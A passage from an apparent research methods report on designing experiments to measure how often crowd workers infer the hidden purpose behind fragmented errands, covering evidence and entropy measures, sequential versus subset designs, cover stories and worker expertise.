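The two figures differ because the evidence figure depends only on the right purpose, while entropy depends on all eight, and half of the raters are still spread over the seven wrong ones. The share for each wrong purpose has fallen from 12.5% to about 7.1%, which is $\log_2(0.071/0.125) \approx -0.8$ bits of evidence. Averaging the evidence over all eight purposes, weighted by their current shares, gives the drop in entropy, $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-0.8) \approx 0.6$ bits.

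Evidence for the true purpose is a better measure than entropy of how much a job reveals about its purpose. Suppose half of the raters of the old photographs choose the memorial, and the rest are split evenly among the other seven purposes, including the party. Entropy is again 2.4 bits, although most raters have been misled, but the evidence for the party is now −0.8 bits. Entropy is still worth reporting because it shows whether raters who missed the party agreed on something else.

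In practice, the eight purposes won't be equally likely guesses to begin with. A separate group should see only the list and a sentence saying that somebody hired a person for an errand. If 5% of this group choose the surprise party, 5% should replace 12.5% in the formula, and the evidence in the cake example becomes $\log_2(0.5/0.05) \approx 3.3$ bits.

Five raters per text, as Gadiraju and colleagues used, may be enough for an average clarity rating, but it's far too few to estimate the share of raters who choose each purpose. With 100 raters, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which puts the evidence between roughly 1.7 and 2.3 bits. Small samples also make entropy look too low. If 30 raters chose at random, the calculation would give about 2.8 bits on average instead of 3, so a useless text would seem informative. A purpose that nobody chooses has a share of zero,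 whose logarithm is undefined, so researchers usually add a small constant to every count.

The share of raters who choose a purpose also doesn't show how certain each rater was. If half of the raters choose the party, every rater might have been torn between it and something else, or half might have been certain of it while the other half never thought of it. Asking each rater to divide 100 points among the eight purposes would tell these cases apart.

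Raters know they're supposed to guess, so their choices show what a text reveals to somebody looking for a purpose. Workers in the main experiment are thinking about bakeries. If a text gives the raters 2 bits of information but hardly any workers name the party, the text contained a clue that the workers didn't use.

### Reading about a job and doing it

The cheapest experiment asks people to read a job description and say what they think the job is for, but people who do the job learn much more. For example, a worker scanning the staff photographs sees the same woman behind the same desk from 1991 onwards. A worker taking a blank card round an office may not need to infer its purpose, because a colleague will eventually ask whether the card is for Margaret.

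Doing a job can also make people less likely to notice its purpose. Someone reading the description can give it their full attention, while a worker measuring a function room also has to keep the tape measure straight. Whether the extra cues from doing the job outweigh the distraction probably depends on the job, and no published experiment seems to have measured this for hidden purposes.

The closest evidence is weak. Brutger and colleagues found that describing a scenario as hypothetical made no difference in any of their three experiments. This is mildly reassuring about asking people to imagine a job, but participants in those experiments read text and didn't handle photographs. Wu and Quinn found no significant difference in how enjoyable a task seemed to workers who only inspected it and workers who completed it (p = 0.0556). That result can't show that the two groups agree, because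 it is so close to the threshold and the workers who only inspected the task gave just three ratings per version. The comparison also measured enjoyment, which is very different from inferring a purpose.

Wu and Quinn concede that workers who rated screenshots may have missed problems that appear only during the work. Workers who only read descriptions may miss clues to a subtask's purpose in the same way. Researchers who use descriptions alone should say that their curve applies to people who read job listings, such as moderators, and may be too low for people who do the jobs.

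Three groups would separate the effects. The first reads only the job description, the second also sees everything a worker came across, such as the photographs or a transcript of the call to the bakery, and the third does the job. A difference between the first two groups comes from this extra material, and any further difference in the third comes from doing the work. The norming sample should rate the photographs and transcripts too, because a description that reveals 0.5 bits may come with photographs that reveal 3.

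Staged jobs keep the cues the same for everyone. Workers can crop and label the photographs online, and a researcher with a script can answer the phone as the bakery. The card is harder to stage, because actors have to play the library staff and give each worker the same hints. Real offices would be more natural, but a colleague there might reveal the purpose to some workers and not others.

Because staging is expensive, researchers can test every level of specificity with descriptions and stage only a few jobs, at the lowest and highest levels. If doing the job raises the naming rate by about 15 points at both levels, they can shift the rest of the curve by a similar amount with some confidence. If it raises the rate by 30 points at the lowest level and not at all at the highest, workers are learning from the photographs what the instructions left out, and the results from descriptions can't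 be used to predict results from the real work.

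## Varying how many fragments each worker sees

In the experiments described so far, each worker does one job. But an account that needs eight jobs done might give several to the same person. Researchers could test how much that helps the person name the hidden purpose with either of two proposed designs. Both keep all eight of the party's jobs at the same level of detail, so that only the number of jobs per worker changes.

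In a *subset design*, a computer randomly assigns each worker to do 1, 2, 4 or all 8 of the jobs and picks which ones at random. The worker does them one after another and only then answers a question about what they were for. With 400 workers, each group has 100, and the share of a group that names the party is one point on the detection curve.

In a *sequential design*, every worker does all eight jobs in a random order and writes a guess after each one. A worker's first four jobs are also a random set of four, so the two designs would estimate the same curve if asking workers to guess did not affect their later guesses.

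### Asking once or asking eight times

The sequential design is much more precise. Suppose 30% of workers can name the party after four jobs and 50% after eight. In the subset design, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 6.8 \text{ points},$$

so the 20-point rise could easily come out as 7 points or 33. In the sequential design, the same 400 people supply both rates. If nobody who names the party later gives up the idea, 20% of them go from wrong to right between the fourth job and the eighth, and the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/400} = 2$ points. The subset design would need about 4,600 workers to do as well. Sequential workers do more jobs each, but researchers would still pay for only 3,200 jobs instead of about 17,000.

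The sequential design also shows when each worker guesses the purpose. A curve that climbs slowly could mean that every worker gradually becomes surer, or that each one suddenly thinks of a party but at a different job, and the subset design can't distinguish between the two.

But each question about purpose also prompts workers to look for one in the next job, so the sequential curve may be too high for ordinary workers, who are not asked. Researchers can measure this effect by adding a *once-asked group*, which does the same eight jobs in random order but guesses only at the end. After each earlier job, these workers answer a dull question, such as how clear the instructions were, so that both groups stop equally often. Any difference beyond chance in how often the two groups name the purpose after the eighth job comes from the seven earlier questions about it. Researchers don't need a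 once-asked group for a single job, because workers in the sequential design make their first guess before answering any other questions.

With 100 workers asked once and 400 asked repeatedly, the comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 percentage points. Detecting a smaller difference would take more workers. The study should also use both conditions with separate workers on the announced staff lunch. If repeated questions make those workers guess a surprise party more often too, some of the increase in correct guesses on the party plan comes from a greater tendency to guess a surprise party.

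The subset design is the better choice for researchers who can run only one. Hiring more workers makes it more precise, but doesn't reduce the suspicion that the sequential design's repeated questions cause. The sequential design suits platform moderators better because they are already looking for hidden purposes.

### Guessing a word before it ends

Psychologists have used both designs for decades to study how people recognise speech. In the *gating* method, listeners hear the beginning of a word, guess the word, then hear slightly more and guess again. Grosjean (1980), in *Spoken word recognition processes and the gating paradigm*, played 48 nouns to 24 students in fragments that grew by 30 milliseconds each time. After each fragment, the students wrote down a guess and marked how sure they were.

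Grosjean's main measure was the *isolation point*, which is how much of a word a listener needs to hear to guess it correctly and not change the guess afterwards. A study of hidden purposes could record the job after which a worker names the party and doesn't change the answer. But when a listener never guessed a word, Grosjean entered the word's full length as the isolation point. Doing the same for workers would count people who never thought of a party as having named it at the eighth job, and would hide a ceiling below 100% on the share of workers who name it. Researchers should record these workers as not having named it.

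Critics of gating worried that hearing the same beginning repeatedly helped listeners. Cotton and Grosjean (1984), in *The gating paradigm*, tested this with 80 new people in ten groups of eight. Each group heard its words at only one length, and the number of correct guesses didn't differ significantly from the original study's at any length. When the words followed a short piece of sentence and listeners heard very little of them, those who had heard each word at increasing lengths were less confident in their guesses. Cotton and Grosjean suggest that these listeners had learned from earlier mistakes to be careful.

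Later evidence was less reassuring. In *The gating paradigm*, Walley, Michela and Wood (1995) compared the usual method, in which listeners hear all the fragments of one word in a row, with one in which they heard the shortest fragment of every word, then the next-shortest of every word, and so on. Both methods involved the same number of guesses, but people typically did worse with the usual one. Listeners may have stuck to their earlier guesses, or may have taken each new fragment as a hint that the last guess was wrong. Workers could do the same. Somebody who writes "a memorial" after scanning the photographs may keep that guess when the cake and the bunting come up, so repeated questions could lower the naming rate as well as raise it.

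These studies can't show how large the effect would be for hidden purposes, because all the listeners knew there was a word to guess. The once-asked group mainly tests what happens when workers don't know there is anything to guess. Grosjean (1996) also concedes in *Gating*, a summary of the method, that nobody had shown that people's written guesses reflect the candidates in their minds.

### Guessing a goal before the actor reaches it

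Experiments on goal inference are closer to the subject, since participants watch part of a sequence of actions and judge its purpose. According to *inverse planning*, an early theory of how they do this (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), observers assume that people act fairly efficiently, and they favour the goals that would make the observed actions sensible.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, tested a program built on a similar idea. The program and eight people in a pilot study tracked a figure through a maze with locked doors, keys and three coloured gems. At every sixth step, the people judged which gem the figure was after. They did this for ten routes, six of which were inefficient or failed. On one route, the figure picks up a key and seems to be heading for the yellow gem, then turns back for a second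 key needed to reach the blue one. The average judgement shifted from yellow to blue. Workers' guesses could reverse in the same way, so researchers should record every guess instead of stopping at the first correct one.

Across all ten routes, the program's estimates correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for an older method. This is good evidence for the program, but a correlation with averages doesn't show how many people had found the right gem by a given step, and eight people are too few for a detection curve.

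Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, recruited 120 people to judge which of four gems a human and a robot were working together to reach in a maze. Participants gave their judgements at four or five points on each route. Half of them also read one instruction from the human at the start, such as a request to unlock the blue door, and they settled on the right gem sooner. A single early clue can therefore change how people read what follows, which is a reason to randomise the order of jobs.

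Participants in both maze experiments knew there was a goal and saw all the candidate goals on the screen, so the results probably overstate how often workers would find a hidden purpose.

### Why fragments can reveal more together

Lasecki and colleagues call an attack a *reconstruction* when somebody pieces together information that is harmless in small amounts. They argue that the harm either grows faster than the number of pieces or jumps suddenly. Words from a private document make more sense as their context builds up, while partial pictures of a credit card may be useless until they cover the whole number. As a real example, they cite an estimate that postcode, gender and date of birth together identify 87% of people in the United States, although each reveals very little by itself.

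Celis, Reddy and colleagues (2016) turned the same concern into mathematics for jobs such as digitising forms. They define *information loss functions*, which measure how much private information leaks under a given assignment of pieces to workers. For a medical form, one could write

$$L(\{\text{name}\}) = 0, \quad L(\{\text{diagnosis}\}) = 0, \quad L(\{\text{name, diagnosis}\}) > 0,$$

since a name without a diagnosis is no secret, and neither is a diagnosis without a name. Celis and colleagues then designed algorithms for handing out the pieces. When the requester decides who gets what, the loss can be zero. When workers pick their own pieces, the algorithms can only limit it.

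The functions were built to protect private data, where anyone who holds both the name and the diagnosis has the secret. A hidden purpose also has to be inferred, so someone who has ordered the cake and scanned the photographs still has to think of a party. Researchers could also give every set of fragments its own value, but they would have to measure that value by counting the workers who name the purpose after seeing the set. A norming sample could also rate whole sets, as it rated single texts.

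There is some evidence that people combine clues like this. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal*, showed 29 Mechanical Turk workers eight paths through a warehouse for each of 22 delivery jobs. Participants had to infer which items each job required, although the person on the path could also pick up extra items along the way. In one job, every path was an efficient route to the destination, so no single path showed that any item was required. Participants still identified the two required items, apparently because those items were picked up too often for it to be a coincidence. A model that pooled the eight paths correlated closely with people's answers (0.973), compared with 0.644 for a model that treated each path separately.

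Context similarly helped listeners in Grosjean's 1980 study recognize words. On average, they needed to hear 333 milliseconds of a word on its own, but only 153 when a fuller sentence led up to it, such as one about children riding at a zoo before the word "camel". In the same way, a worker might infer little from a subtask involving bunting if they have done nothing else, but much more if they have just ordered a cake.

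### What separate chances would predict

A rising curve doesn't prove that workers combine fragments, because each extra job is also another chance to guess from that job alone. Suppose each fragment by itself leads 10% of workers to name the party. If every job gave a worker a separate 10% chance, the chance of missing the party four times would be $0.9^4 = 0.656$, so

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

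of workers would name it after four jobs. This is the *independence benchmark*. If 60% named it, that would suggest that workers were putting the fragments together.

The benchmark assumes that all workers are equally perceptive and all fragments equally revealing. Neither is likely. If the same 10% of workers recognise the party from any fragment and nobody else does, the rate stays at 10% however many jobs each worker does. Uneven fragments have the opposite effect. Suppose 80% of workers name the party from the blank card and nobody does from the other seven jobs. The average for one job is still 10%, but half of all sets of four include the card, so 40% of workers would name the party after four jobs without combining clues from different jobs.

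No arrangement can exceed 40% without combination, because that is the sum of four 10% chances. The table gives the range for each number of jobs.

| Fragments | Same workers succeed every time | Separate chances | Successes never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 34% | 40% |
| 8 | 10% | 57% | 80% |

An observed 37% would therefore be weak evidence that workers combine fragments, even though it exceeds the benchmark. The 60% exceeds both the benchmark and the 40% upper limit, but researchers can rely on that comparison only if they know the single-job rate well, because the upper limit multiplies any error in that rate by four. With 100 workers in each group, the margin of error on the 20-point gap between 60% and 40% is about 25 points. Raising the single-job group to 400 workers cuts the margin to about 15 points, so that group should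 be the largest.

Habitual guesses also need attention. Some people would guess a surprise party from any errand, and doing four errands doesn't give them four chances to have the habit. If 5% of workers are like this, and they account for half of the single-job rate, separate chances predict only about 23% after four jobs. (The staff lunch shows how common such guesses are.)

Beating the benchmark would show that workers pool their clues, but not that any two clues have a special meaning together. Suppose a worker starts with odds of 1 to 19 that an errand is for a surprise party, and each job triples the odds. The probability goes from 5% to 14% after one job, 32% after two, 59% after three and 81% after four. A worker who writes down "party" only when it seems more likely than not would first do so after the third job. Clues that simply add up can therefore produce a sudden jump in correct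 guesses. To find a special combination, researchers have to compare pairs whose members are equally revealing alone. If the cake and the employee's day off together lead far more workers to the party than other such pairs do, the combination itself is revealing.

### Which fragments, and in what order

A worker who does more jobs is more likely to get the blank card, the job that reveals the plan. If jobs are assigned at random, the card goes to one in eight workers who do a single job, a quarter of those who do two, half of those who do four, and everybody who does eight. Researchers should therefore plot separate curves for workers who got the card and workers who didn't. If both curves are flat and far apart, the number of jobs itself hardly matters, and a platform that limited it would only reduce the chance that a worker got the card.

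There are 70 possible sets of four jobs, so a group of 100 workers would have only one or two people on most of them. A standard result in combinatorics gives 14 sets of four that contain every pair of jobs exactly three times and every trio exactly once. If the study used only those 14, about seven workers would get each set and about 21 would get each pair, enough to detect a very large effect.

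Workers who do eight jobs also spend longer working for the requester than workers who do one, and that alone may make them wonder more about the requester. To hold time constant, everyone could do eight jobs, of which 1, 2, 4 or 8 come from the party and the rest are unrelated errands. But the unrelated errands would make the party harder to guess, so this version answers a slightly different question and belongs in a follow-up.

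The unrelated errands also have to be free of hints, because earlier tasks affect later ones. In *How One Microtask Affects Another*, Newell and Ruths (2016) had Mechanical Turk workers write labels for ten images. The first five images varied by group, and the last five were the same for everyone. In an experiment with 476 workers, people who had started with pictures of food described the shared images differently from people who had started with pictures of dance, sport and music. The two groups' word distributions differed by at least 51.3%, on a scale where 0% means identical and 100% means no overlap. In a second experiment, with 1,666 workers and different images, the difference was at least 30.6%.

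The effect faded from 28.1% on the first shared image to 12.4% on the fifth, where it was still significant. Its direction was also hard to predict. People who had just labelled food used the word "food" less and chose more specific words. An errand about balloons might make a later worker think of parties, or it might make bunting seem too ordinary to mention.

The experiment is meant to study some of this carry-over, such as when a worker connects the bunting with the cake. Each worker sees fragments of only one plan, which prevents unwanted carry-over from another. Workers will still have come from other requesters' jobs, but random assignment spreads the influence of those jobs across the groups.

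To separate an image's content from its position, Newell and Ruths rotated the shared images so that each appeared once in every position. But rotation keeps most jobs next to the same neighbour. If the bunting nearly always follows the cake, researchers can't tell whether the bunting is revealing on its own or only after a cake. For eight jobs, a balanced Latin square gives eight orders in which each job appears once in every position and comes directly after every other job exactly once. The sequential design should use these orders, with equal numbers of workers on each.

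### Gaps between jobs, and workers who compare notes

An organiser would probably spread the errands over days or weeks. Workers might forget the cake by the time they price the bunting, or they might use the extra time to work out what the errands are for. A study could randomly assign some workers to do all their jobs in one sitting and others to do one a day, with the same requester name throughout. Another version could use a different name for each job, to test whether workers connect the jobs without being told they are related.

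Workers drop out when the gaps between jobs are long. If 80% of workers return after each gap, only 21% ($0.8^7$) finish eight jobs, but 51% finish four and 80% finish two. Two or four jobs are therefore more practical than eight. Researchers should also survey the workers who drop out, since they may have left because they were suspicious.

Crowd workers talk to each other by phone, in forums and in person, often to pass on news about good jobs. If one worker posted "it's for a surprise party" in a forum, it could spoil an experiment, because later workers would name a purpose they had only read about. Researchers can reduce this risk by running all groups at the same time and finishing quickly. They should also check whether naming rates rise during the day and ask workers at the end whether they had heard anything about the jobs.

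Workers' answers may reveal contact that nobody admits to. In *Sensitive Task Assignments in Crowdsourcing Markets with Colluding Workers*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2018) use workers' answers to estimate the probability that two of them are colluding, then divide sensitive information among workers unlikely to share it. In a study of hidden purposes, a shared wrong guess would be a useful sign of contact if the guess was odd. Several workers might independently guess an exhibition, but if five of them write that the errands are for a llama's birthday, they have probably talked to each other.

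Communication between workers is also worth studying for its own sake, because workers who have seen only two fragments each can together have seen the whole plan. Researchers could give four workers two different jobs each, then put them in a chat room and ask the group what the jobs were for. A group has four people who might think of the party, so its success rate should be compared with the chance that at least one of four separate workers names it. If 15% of workers can name the party after two jobs, that chance is $1 - 0.85^4 \approx 48\%$, and the chat groups would have to beat 48% to show that talking helped. Each group counts as one result in the analysis, so 100 results would take 400 workers.

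## Varying the cover story

In the designs so far, everyone on the party plan gets the same reason for the job, "errands for the library". A different reason could change what workers guess. A worker told that the cake is for a staff lunch may not look for another explanation, while one told that it is for a stocktake may start wondering at once. Another proposed design would test this by giving different workers different reasons for the same job. Researchers would need a better measure of a cover story's quality than their own opinion.

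### Four versions of the reason

Chance assigns each worker to one of four conditions. For the cake, they could be these:

| Condition | What the worker reads |
|---|---|
| No reason | Order a cake. |
| True but general reason | Order a cake. It is one of several errands for the library. |
| Fitting false reason | Order a cake. It is for the library's staff lunch. |
| Ill-fitting false reason | Order a cake. It is for the library's annual stocktake. |

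All four groups should see that the requester is a library. Otherwise the group given no reason would also lack that clue to the purpose. That group's text needs padding to match the length of the others.

Workers can judge only how well a reason fits the job, not whether it is true. The lunch reason is false for the party plan but true for the matched control plan, the announced staff lunch, so workers on both plans can read the same sentence.

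The stocktake reason is false on both plans, so a worker on the lunch plan who doubts it is right, and researchers can't count the doubt as a false alarm. This reason needs its own control plan, in which the library really does hold a stocktake and buys a cake for the people counting the books. The reason would then be true but still sound odd, and researchers could measure how often workers distrust an honest requester who gives a strange explanation.

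### Rating the reasons

Raters in a norming sample can score each reason from 1 to 7 for *plausibility* and for *fit*. For plausibility, they see the reason without the job and judge how likely a library would be to hire somebody for that purpose. For fit, they see both and judge how well the reason, if true, would explain the instructions. Different people should rate plausibility and fit, because someone who has just read about the cake may find the stocktake less believable in general.

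A reason's plausibility and fit ratings can differ. A stocktake is a plausible reason because libraries hold them, but it doesn't explain a cake. A cake-eating contest would explain the cake, but a library is unlikely to organise one. If the ill-fitting reason were also the less plausible one, researchers couldn't tell which problem had made workers suspicious, so they should compare reasons that are about equally plausible but differ in fit.

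Researchers also need several reasons of each kind, just as they need several plans. The reasons should cover the whole fit scale, including the middle, because the aim is to measure the effect of fit, not to find the most convincing story. The analysis can then use the mean fit rating for each pairing of reason and job, such as 2.4 or 6.1, instead of the labels "ill-fitting" and "fitting".

If ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 50 raters give a mean with a standard error of about 0.2. Three reasons, eight jobs and four levels of detail make 96 combinations. At 50 ratings each, these would take 4,800 ratings, or 600 people giving eight each. Nobody should rate two reasons for the same job, because the stocktake reason would look worse beside the staff lunch reason than it does to a worker who sees only the stocktake.

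Psychologists have a related method, which Corneille and Lush call a pre-experimental inquiry in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*. People who don't take part in an experiment learn what it involves and say what they would expect. In their example, a 1967 study by Bem, observers given the participants' instructions and materials could anticipate the participants' responses. This is encouraging, but raters read more closely than workers do, so a fit rating of 6 doesn't mean most workers will believe the reason. Researchers should still ask the workers themselves, after they have made their guesses.

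### Settling curiosity or attracting it

Giving workers a reason for a subtask, even a weak one, might satisfy their curiosity, but it might also give them something to doubt. A worker who orders a cake without being told why can assume any ordinary purpose, but one who is given "stocktake" as the reason has to reconcile that with the cake.

Comparing the lunch with the stocktake can't separate these two accounts. Both predict that more workers will name the party when they read the stocktake reason, either because a poor reason settles less curiosity or because it attracts attention. The informative comparison is between the ill-fitting reason and no reason at all, as these invented naming rates show:

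| What reasons do | No reason | Fitting false reason | Ill-fitting false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only settle curiosity | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Only attract attention when they fit badly | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Both | 30% | 15% | 40% |

If reasons only satisfy curiosity, even one that fits poorly should bring the rate below 30%. A rate above 30% means that the poor fit helped workers find the party. A rate of exactly 30% would be ambiguous, because the two effects could cancel out. Researchers could then look at reasons with other fit ratings, since the effects are unlikely to cancel at every level of fit. The true but general reason tests whether workers need a specific explanation or are content with almost any.

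Naming has to be the main outcome here, because workers without a reason have no stated purpose to disbelieve.

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) studied motivation in a real labour market by giving some workers a reason for their task and others none. They hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers to mark cells in medical images, without telling them it was an experiment. One group was told that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers. A second group was given no reason and marked "objects of interest". A third group was also given no reason, and was warned that nobody would keep their work.

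Workers who were given a reason for the task were more likely to finish at least one image (80.6%) than those given no reason (76.2%) or those who expected their work to be thrown away (72.3%). They were also more likely than workers given no reason to mark five or more images (45.6% against 37.1%), even though the pay fell with each image. They were not significantly more accurate.

These numbers measure willingness to work, not curiosity or suspicion. The only signs of guessing come from a comment box that about 24% of respondents used. One worker in the no-reason group had assumed the objects were cells, which made the job "kind of interesting". So at least one worker who was given no reason guessed the right one, but the experiment didn't measure how many others did. The tumour reason was itself a cover story, since the images were ten photoshopped look-alikes and the work served an economics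 experiment. The final survey asked whether the task had a purpose, but not whether workers believed the one they were given.

A test of hidden purposes would have to present the reason more sparingly than Chandler and Kapelner did. They also thanked workers and told them that researchers had too many images to label, and workers heard words such as "tumour" and "cells" 16 times before they started. Any of this could have made people stay. Giving the reason in one sentence, without thanks, would make its effect easier to see.

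Giving workers a reason for the subtask can also change who is left to answer questions at the end. Suppose 30% of the workers who finish when given no reason can name the party, and that giving a reason has no effect on guessing but raises the share who finish from 76.2% to 80.6%. The rate would then be anywhere from 28.4%, if none of the extra finishers can name the party, to 33.8%, if all of them can. A gap of a few points between conditions could come entirely from who stayed, which is another argument for also asking the workers who leave.

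### Rejecting the story without finding the purpose

A worker who stops believing the cover story, such as a staff lunch, still has to guess the real purpose, such as a party. In *The Red Herring technique*, Laney, Kaasa and colleagues (2007) studied people who knew the stated purpose was false and had to guess the real one. They wanted to plant false childhood memories about asparagus in 187 students. Their cover story was a study of personality and food preferences, but they included questions suggesting that the real subject was childhood obesity. This was the *red herring*, a decoy for anyone who doubted the cover story.

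The students came to two sessions a week apart. At the second, 126 of them read a fake computer profile stating that as children they had either loved asparagus or been sick after eating it. The other 61 got a profile that didn't mention asparagus. At the end, all the students learned that the cover story was false and wrote down what they thought the study was about. Then they chose from a list of nine purposes and "none of the above".

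| Answer | Written guess | Choice from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity or healthy eating (the red herring) | 44% | 34% |
| False memories (the true purpose) | 8% | 20% |

Another 31% wrote something about memory or consistency without mentioning false memories. Of the 38 students who picked the true purpose from the list, 26 had not written it down a page earlier. A list can evidently help people recognise a purpose they had not thought of.

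Six of the 61 students without the asparagus line (10%) gave the false-memory answer to at least one of the two questions, which is something like a false-alarm rate. Of the 126 whose profile contained the planted memory, 34 (27%) did. Some of the correct answers therefore probably came from people who had little evidence for them.

The red herring may have kept some participants from guessing the true purpose. With it, 8% of participants wrote down the true purpose, compared with 20% in an earlier false-memory study from the same laboratory that had no red herring. But participants weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. A proper test would randomly leave out the red herring for half the participants.

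Laney and colleagues also told the students about the deception before they guessed, so the results don't show how many had noticed it for themselves. One student who guessed correctly wrote that until that question they had believed the study was about food and personality. Knowing about the deception didn't always help students find it. In interviews immediately afterwards, only nine of 41 expressed suspicion about the fake profile.

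For the party, a low naming rate therefore doesn't prove that workers believed the cover story. They may have rejected the staff lunch and guessed a memorial instead. Researchers should keep the wrong guesses and count workers who repeat the stated reason separately from those who propose another purpose.

### Belief and obedience

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962 show how hard it can be to establish afterwards whether people believed a cover story. Milgram told participants that he was studying how punishment affects learning, but he wanted to know how long they would keep giving electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. *The Obedience Experiments* describes how each participant tested a "learner" on pairs of words and pressed a switch to shock him after every mistake, with the shocks rising from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks.

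According to Gizmodo, Milgram claimed that 75% of participants believed the situation was real, while the historian Gina Perry put the figure at about half in an earlier book. The gap may partly depend on how one counts people who had some doubts. Measuring belief on a scale from 0 to 100 would avoid having to decide that in advance.

Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed unpublished work by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, on whether belief was related to the shocks people gave. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, reports that they used 656 questionnaires. 56% of the participants had refused to continue at some point, and those who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to refuse. Perry and colleagues found that in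 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed the learner was in pain gave milder shocks on average than those who didn't. If belief made no difference and the versions were independent, 18 or more would show this pattern about 0.5% of the time.

The relationship is probably real, but its cause is less certain because nobody randomly assigned belief. Doubters may have continued because they thought nobody was being hurt, or people who had gone to 450 volts may have preferred to say later that they had never believed it. Perry and colleagues discuss whether the questionnaires were reliable. Smeulers (2020), in *Milgram Revisited*, cites Perry's estimate that Milgram didn't immediately tell about 75% of his 780 participants the truth, and that some waited months to learn it. Answers collected afterwards can mix what people believed at the time with what they have learned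 since, so researchers should ask about belief before revealing anything.

The questionnaires measured whether participants believed the shocks were real, not whether they guessed the experiment's purpose. A participant could have been sure the learner was in pain and still suspected that the experiment was about obedience. But the results show that doubting a cover story can go with *more* compliance. A worker who doesn't believe the staff lunch is real might likewise decide that the job is a harmless test and finish it, so researchers can't use refusals to measure disbelief.

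Another problem with Milgram's design was that changing the situation could also change how believable it was. Obedience fell from 62.5% when participants could only hear the learner to 40% when he sat in the same room. Participants may have felt more responsible for a man they could see, or they may have found his pain more convincing. The same problem arises whenever a change to a worker's job also changes how well the cover story fits it.

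### When more detail breaks the story

The ladder of detail produces this problem directly. "For the staff lunch" explains an instruction to order a cake, but not an instruction to keep the order secret. A norming sample might give ratings like these, which are invented:

| Instructions on the party plan | Fit of "staff lunch" | Fit of "stocktake" |
|---|---|---|
| Order a cake | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Add the number 35 in icing | 5.0 | 2.2 |
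| Deliver it to the back door at 3:30 on Friday | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Use a plain box and don't phone | 2.3 | 1.9 |

How well a reason fits therefore depends on the job. The lunch belongs in the "fitting" condition on the lowest rung, but on the top rung it explains the job hardly any better than the stocktake does. Researchers who rated each reason only once, with the vaguest instructions, would give the lunch a 6.1 on every rung and wrongly conclude that fitting reasons stop working when a job is detailed.

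A detail that is neutral under one cover story can become a clue under another. A cake delivered to the front desk at 3:30 fits "errands for the library", but the delivery seems late if the stated reason is lunch. Texts designed to add detail without revealing the party therefore need new ratings for each cover story.

Added detail can help workers in two ways, by pointing to the party and by contradicting the cover story. To separate these effects, researchers need a group without a reason at each level of detail. Suppose the naming rates are as follows:

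| | Least detailed job | Most detailed job |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 4% | 30% |
| Staff lunch | 3% | 42% |

Adding the detail raises the rate of correct guesses by 39 points among workers given the lunch reason and by 26 points among workers given no reason. The 13-point difference is the *interaction*, the extra effect of the detail when it contradicts a reason workers were given. A negative interaction would mean that the lunch reason still reduced correct guesses when it no longer fit the job.

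Measuring an interaction takes many workers because the errors of all four groups add up. With 100 workers in each group, the margin of error on the 13-point interaction is about 14 points, so the true value could be zero. With 400 in each group, the margin falls to about 7 points.

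## Comparing expert and ordinary workers

Expertise is the only one of the four factors that researchers can't simply assign at random, so they have to recruit experts or teach novices. They also have to specify which kind of expertise they mean, because at least three could matter.

*Subject knowledge* is what a worker knows about the activity in the plan. Someone who bakes for office events may realise that a "35" in icing probably refers to years of service, since few people retire at 35. But a baker who packs plain boxes every day may find nothing odd in a request for one.

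*Task experience* is experience doing paid online jobs. A worker who has done thousands of them knows what honest listings look like and how strange they can be.

*Study experience* is experience as a research participant, which teaches people that researchers use cover stories. Frequent participants may write "this is an experiment" whatever the job is. That answer would be correct, but it would not be based on the cake, so researchers should count it separately from both noticing and naming.

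### Measuring expertise without relying on self-description

If a study is open only to caterers, or pays them more, other people have a reason to claim to be caterers. Wessling, Huber and Netzer, in *Character Misrepresentation by Amazon Turk Workers*, assess this problem and propose solutions. Even honest answers about time spent on the site can mislead researchers about a worker's experience. In a survey by Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci (2014), *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, those who had completed the most studies did not report spending more time on the site than anyone else.

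A short test is a better measure of subject knowledge. For the party, it could have ten questions with checkable answers, such as how large a cake feeds 40 people or how much notice a bakery needs. Researchers should first try the test on known caterers and on students. If the caterers don't score higher, the test isn't measuring what caterers know.

The expertise test shouldn't come just before the job. A question about what people write on retirement cakes would reveal that the job is for a retirement party, and even a dull question about cakes would tell workers that cakes are relevant. Testing workers after they guess the purpose avoids this, but they may have learned from the jobs by then. Someone who has spent half an hour phoning bakeries will know how much notice bakeries need, so workers who did eight jobs could look more expert than workers who did one.

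A separate session some weeks earlier solves both problems if the cake questions are scattered among questions on gardening and car repair. However, some workers won't come back. Chandler and colleagues put the usual return rate at over 60% within the first few months, and 44% of their own workers returned after a year. A study that can't lose that many workers should put the test after the guess and compare scores only among workers who did the same jobs.

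Researchers can measure task experience by the platform's count of approved jobs, but this doesn't measure how carefully someone works. A study reported by Cambridge Judge Business School found substantial inattention even among Mechanical Turk's "Master" workers with at least 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of 98% or more.

Records of past studies also show how experienced workers are. Chandler and colleagues pooled their records with those of several collaborators and found that 7,498 workers had completed 16,408 jobs across 132 studies. The busiest 10% of workers completed 41% of the jobs. A study that takes whoever turns up will therefore include many people who have done similar tasks before.

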